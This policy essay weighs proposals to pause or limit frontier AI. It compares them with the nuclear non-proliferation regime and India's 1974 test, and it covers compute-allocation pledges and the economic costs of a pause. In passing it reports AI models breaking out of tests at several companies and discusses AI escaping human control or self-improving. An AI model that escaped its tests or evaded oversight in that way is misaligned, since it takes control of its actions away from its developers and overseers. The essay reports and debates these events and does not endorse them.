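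The ABC poll also suggests that limited AI would not remove some of the most common worries. While 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres, which hospitals and schools would still need for permitted AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, mentions the killer robots of *Terminator* but is most afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. Both MIRI's draft and Aguirre's scheme leave room for such vehicles, so he could still lose his job even if a pause prevented the killer robots.

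### The nuclear bargain and India's test

The best-known agreement to exchange access to a technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promised to share equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

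India never joined, but its case shows how a country can use civilian help to make a nuclear explosive. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run on natural uranium. Running the reactor turned some of the uranium into plutonium, and Indian engineers, some of whom had trained in North America, built a plant to extract it. India had promised to use the foreign help only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements gave nobody the right to inspect the reactor. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

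India could claim to have kept its word because the agreements didn't define "peaceful" clearly enough. A promise to use AI only for "science" would have the same weakness. Canada also supplied a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium. A country that only wants electricity can buy a reactor that runs on imported enriched fuel, and the supplier can take the used fuel back, as the Soviet Union did with several customers.

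The equivalent in AI would be to let a Kenyan hospital use an approved model in a supervised data centre, without giving anyone the model's parameters or the chips to train another. Kenya would then depend on a foreign supplier that could cut off its access. Countries might reasonably want more independence, as India did with nuclear power.

Inspectors would also have less warning with AI. CIRUS had been running for about 14 years when India carried out its test, whereas a company that serves customers with ordinary GPUs could switch them to a training run within days.

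The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed even by its own standards, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the original five. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Israel had probably built its first weapons before it took effect. North Korea joined and later withdrew. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine countries have them today.

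The treaty was not the only reason for that. The Washington Free Beacon points out that many American allies went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them. This seriously weakens the comparison, since no outside power could offer such protection to both the United States and China. Each would have to rely on its ability to detect the other's cheating and respond.

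### Moving computing power from research to users

Some Americans would rather redirect AI companies than stop them. The Institute for Progress suggests a conditional form of "pacing". The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, or into running existing models and building new applications.

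The plan could attract people who doubt that AI will ever automate its own development, because if they are right, companies will never reach the thresholds. But the think tank doesn't say where the thresholds should be. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines on managing the risks, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. It also says that paced development might still be much faster than today's, so its plan is not a pause.

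Companies and outside testers might also disagree about when AI had crossed a threshold. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own tests showed progress speeding up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. If a threshold depended on the speed of progress, a company could choose whichever measurement suited it. A threshold based on how much research AI does without supervision might be easier to apply, though inspectors would need access to the company's records.

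Thayer wants a simpler rule, under which each frontier developer would promise to use at least 75% of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate, again without naming its source, that developers now use less than 40% for inference. He thinks the evaluators whom companies agreed to bring in under September's White House accord could check compliance without a new agency. But besides reviewing safety controls, those evaluators would have to track what every cluster of chips was doing.

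A cap on the share of computing power used for research and training also gets weaker as companies build more data centres. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 for customers and 60 for research and training. Thayer's rule would cut research and training to 25 units. But once the company had 240 units, the rule would allow 60 again. At 63% growth a year, the rate in Bayesian Investor's model, that would take less than two years.

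Thayer believes he already has the pledge he wants from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In September Zuckerberg wrote that one of the best ways to develop AI safely was to commit the "significant majority" of computing power to serving people instead of racing towards self-improvement (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He added that "Meta has made this commitment" (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

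In his original August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues instead that any laboratory that doesn't give its AI substantial computing power for self-improvement will fall behind. He wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build so much capacity that they can devote "enough to recursive self-improvement to remain competitive" and still have most of it left for people's own goals. The technology newsletter Sources read this as a plan to stay in the race. That seems right, and it makes the pledge a poor model for Thayer's rule.

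The essay also gives a reason to doubt that a majority share of computing power would protect anyone. Zuckerberg supposes that a self-improving AI could get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. An AI that did this with 10% of the world's computing power would have about 11 times the effective power of the other 90%. He argues that several laboratories should reach this point at about the same time, check one another, and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour.

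| Plan | Share for users | When it applies | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | No fixed share | After AI research crosses a risk threshold | Not settled; government and industry would develop the tools |
| Thayer | At least 75% | Once companies sign a second accord | Evaluators from the first accord |
| Zuckerberg | "Significant majority" | Already, according to Zuckerberg | No outside body named |

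Tech Policy Press' *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost It at Compute* objects that the companies would decide how to divide the computing power. Thayer's version is better here because it includes a number that outsiders could check.

### Would investors pay for medicine instead?

Supporters of all these plans hope computing power and talent would move to useful work such as medicine. Bayesian Investor assumes that a pause would cut spending on AI training by 90%, and that lower prices would then attract more users. If training and research now take 60% of computing power, the cut would free 54% of the total. Users would have to buy about 2.35 times as much computing power as before to use all of it.

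Owners would probably keep their existing chips running as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity, but they would have much less reason to order new ones. In the model, chip companies lose 56% of their market value at once, and a year later they are still down by about half. A pause could therefore make a large stock of computing power available cheaply, but spending on new data centres would slow.

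Medicine could probably not use much of this stock. Thayer suggests that computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical research and wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, to cure cancer before the president's term ends in January 2029. He notes that AI developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the programme. At $4 per chip per hour, the training run estimated earlier for a DNA model the size of Evo 2 would cost around $5 million, so the commitment would pay for nearly 500 such runs. Data, laboratory work and clinical trials are more likely to hold biologists back.

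Supporters of a pause can argue that it would make drug trials easier to fund. The model forecasts interest rates of about 11% in 2029 without a pause and 7% with one, because AI companies would borrow less. If a drug will earn $1 billion 12 years from now, that income is worth about $286 million today at 11% interest and $444 million at 7%, so a pause would give investors more reason to fund slow medical projects. The model also forecasts that shares outside AI would fall by 12% at the start of a pause but recover almost completely within a year.

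These forecasts depend on economic growth otherwise rising to 30% a year by 2040. The model's "implied" loss for AI companies is $840 trillion, which is odd because the model values the entire S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at only $72 trillion. The sector estimates are more plausible, but they are still one investor's guesses.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* argued that investment leaving one industry moves to the next most attractive one. That might well be robotics, where Bayesian Investor expects progress to continue at about the same speed. Another commenter thought that only the mass replacement of human labour could justify AI companies' valuations. If so, their investors never paid for medical research as such and might not start during a pause.

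Many researchers at frontier companies would lose money too, because they receive part of their pay in shares, which lose about two-thirds of their value in the model. Some would leave for medical companies if those companies could pay them, but others would go into finance or robotics. A government that wants them in medicine would probably have to fund the jobs and laboratories itself.

The model's central estimate is that the whole S&P 500 would immediately fall by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion. Even if most of AI's value comes from existing models, the index falls by 22.2%. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a fall of 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. The rules after the pause matter more, and the fall ranges from 24.5% if they are weak to 30.3% if they are aggressive. Investors would therefore have good reason to lobby over the terms of the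 restart as well as its date. Bayesian Investor predicts "medium-sized" political pressure to weaken a pause, but also strong support for one from voters who fear for their jobs.

### The case against pausing at all

The argument that a pause would forgo AI's benefits is older than today's models. Three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission made it in *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to the 2023 open letter published by the R Street Institute. Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic were using AI to detect strokes and cancers early, and the three members expected AI to help control fusion reactors. They thought existing laws could probably deal with most of the harm.

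The letter asked only for a halt to training stronger models, so it would not have stopped hospitals from using software that finds tumours. Much of what R Street wanted to protect could continue under the plans described in earlier sections. But R Street's argument still applies to improvements that nobody has made yet, and their size is hard to estimate. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much of AI's benefit would be lost with each year of a pause and said he had seen no great analysis of the question.

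The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a broader version of this argument. It claims that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth at least tenfold, and it compares a pause now to a pause on electricity in 1880. The comparison is awkward for supporters of limited AI. People in 1880 had arc lamps and early light bulbs but no practical way to send power over long distances, so decades of spreading those devices would have given them only a small part of what electricity later provided. Supporters have to reply that AI, unlike electricity, threatens to escape human control, and anyone who doesn't believe that will find the comparison persuasive.

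In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause after AI models had broken out of tests at several companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026) that halting the frontier would let attackers catch up with defenders. He argued that criminals don't need the best models because they can make up for a weaker one with more skilled labour, whereas defenders stay ahead by using the frontier model.

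This is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone. Under a worldwide freeze, attackers could only catch up to a fixed level of ability, and defenders would have time to repair their software, as Mozilla has been doing.

Londoño also welcomes the viruses that Stanford scientists designed with AI. They infect bacteria, and in the laboratory they quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. He is right that they are promising, because they might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't, but biosecurity experts worry that somebody might try to extend the method to viruses that infect people. The other things he says a pause would stop, such as software that finds potholes and AI advice for Kenyan farmers, are mostly limited systems that could stay in use.

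The Washington Free Beacon adds that treaties come too late for AI hacking tools. Chinese hackers have already used a program built on a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and the article argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cyber defences under such conditions. A freeze would let both sides keep their existing tools, but each would have to trust that the other wasn't secretly building better ones, and the equipment to check that isn't ready.

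President Trump objects to a slowdown because of China and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In its 2023 initiative, China opposed efforts to obstruct other countries' AI development, and its new dialogue with the United States doesn't commit it to slow down. Both governments could probably accept more talks and shared safety guidelines without changing these positions, but a pause would require more than either has offered so far.

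Some opponents also have money at stake. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for training, says AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it shows that the chip industry would fight hardest against a halt.

### The case for stopping deployment too

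People who want a more complete halt object that limited AI use would keep the industry rich, skilled and ready to resume the race. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would ban the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports. It would limit the growth of ordinary AI use as well as training.

AI companies' revenue during a pause is a real difficulty, because they could use it to buy more chips and keep their engineers together. In Bayesian Investor's model, AI revenue grows by about a third in the second year of the pause and reaches $1.67 trillion in 2030. If the stock of chips grew by 40% a year through a four-year pause, it would be 3.8 times as large at the end, and a training run that once took five months could take about six weeks. Better algorithms would shorten the run further.

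Supporters of limited AI can reply that a larger stock of chips would do little for training if factories made only chips that can run models but not train them. Governments could also cap the total number of AI chips, but a low cap would leave hospitals and schools competing with everyone else for computing power.

Permitted use would also give some users a reason to ask for exemptions. A hospital that relied on a frozen model would soon learn its faults and might ask for permission to correct them. Each request could be reasonable, but granting many of them could gradually undo the pause.

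Controls on nuclear technology have been loosened under political and commercial pressure. After India's 1974 test, the exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control their sales. In 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main rules, although India had tested weapons again in 1998 and still hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American government pushed for the exemption, and American companies that hoped to sell reactors to India lobbied for it.

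Some of those who profited from permitted AI would want the pause to continue. A company whose approved model had little competition could profit greatly from a long pause, and it would lose that position if rivals could train better models. Its competitors and the chip makers would lobby to end the pause. A complete halt would avoid this conflict but would meet immediate opposition, because half of Americans think AI is good for them and many businesses already depend on it. Politicians would find it much easier to defend banning a future product than removing one that people use every day.

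The outcome could also depend on whether the pause ends or continues if politicians do nothing. If it lapses unless both governments renew it, those who want to restart need to win over only one of them. Patients could fairly ask for renewal dates, which would have this effect. If the pause continues until both governments agree to end it, its supporters have the advantage, including any company whose approved model has no competitors.
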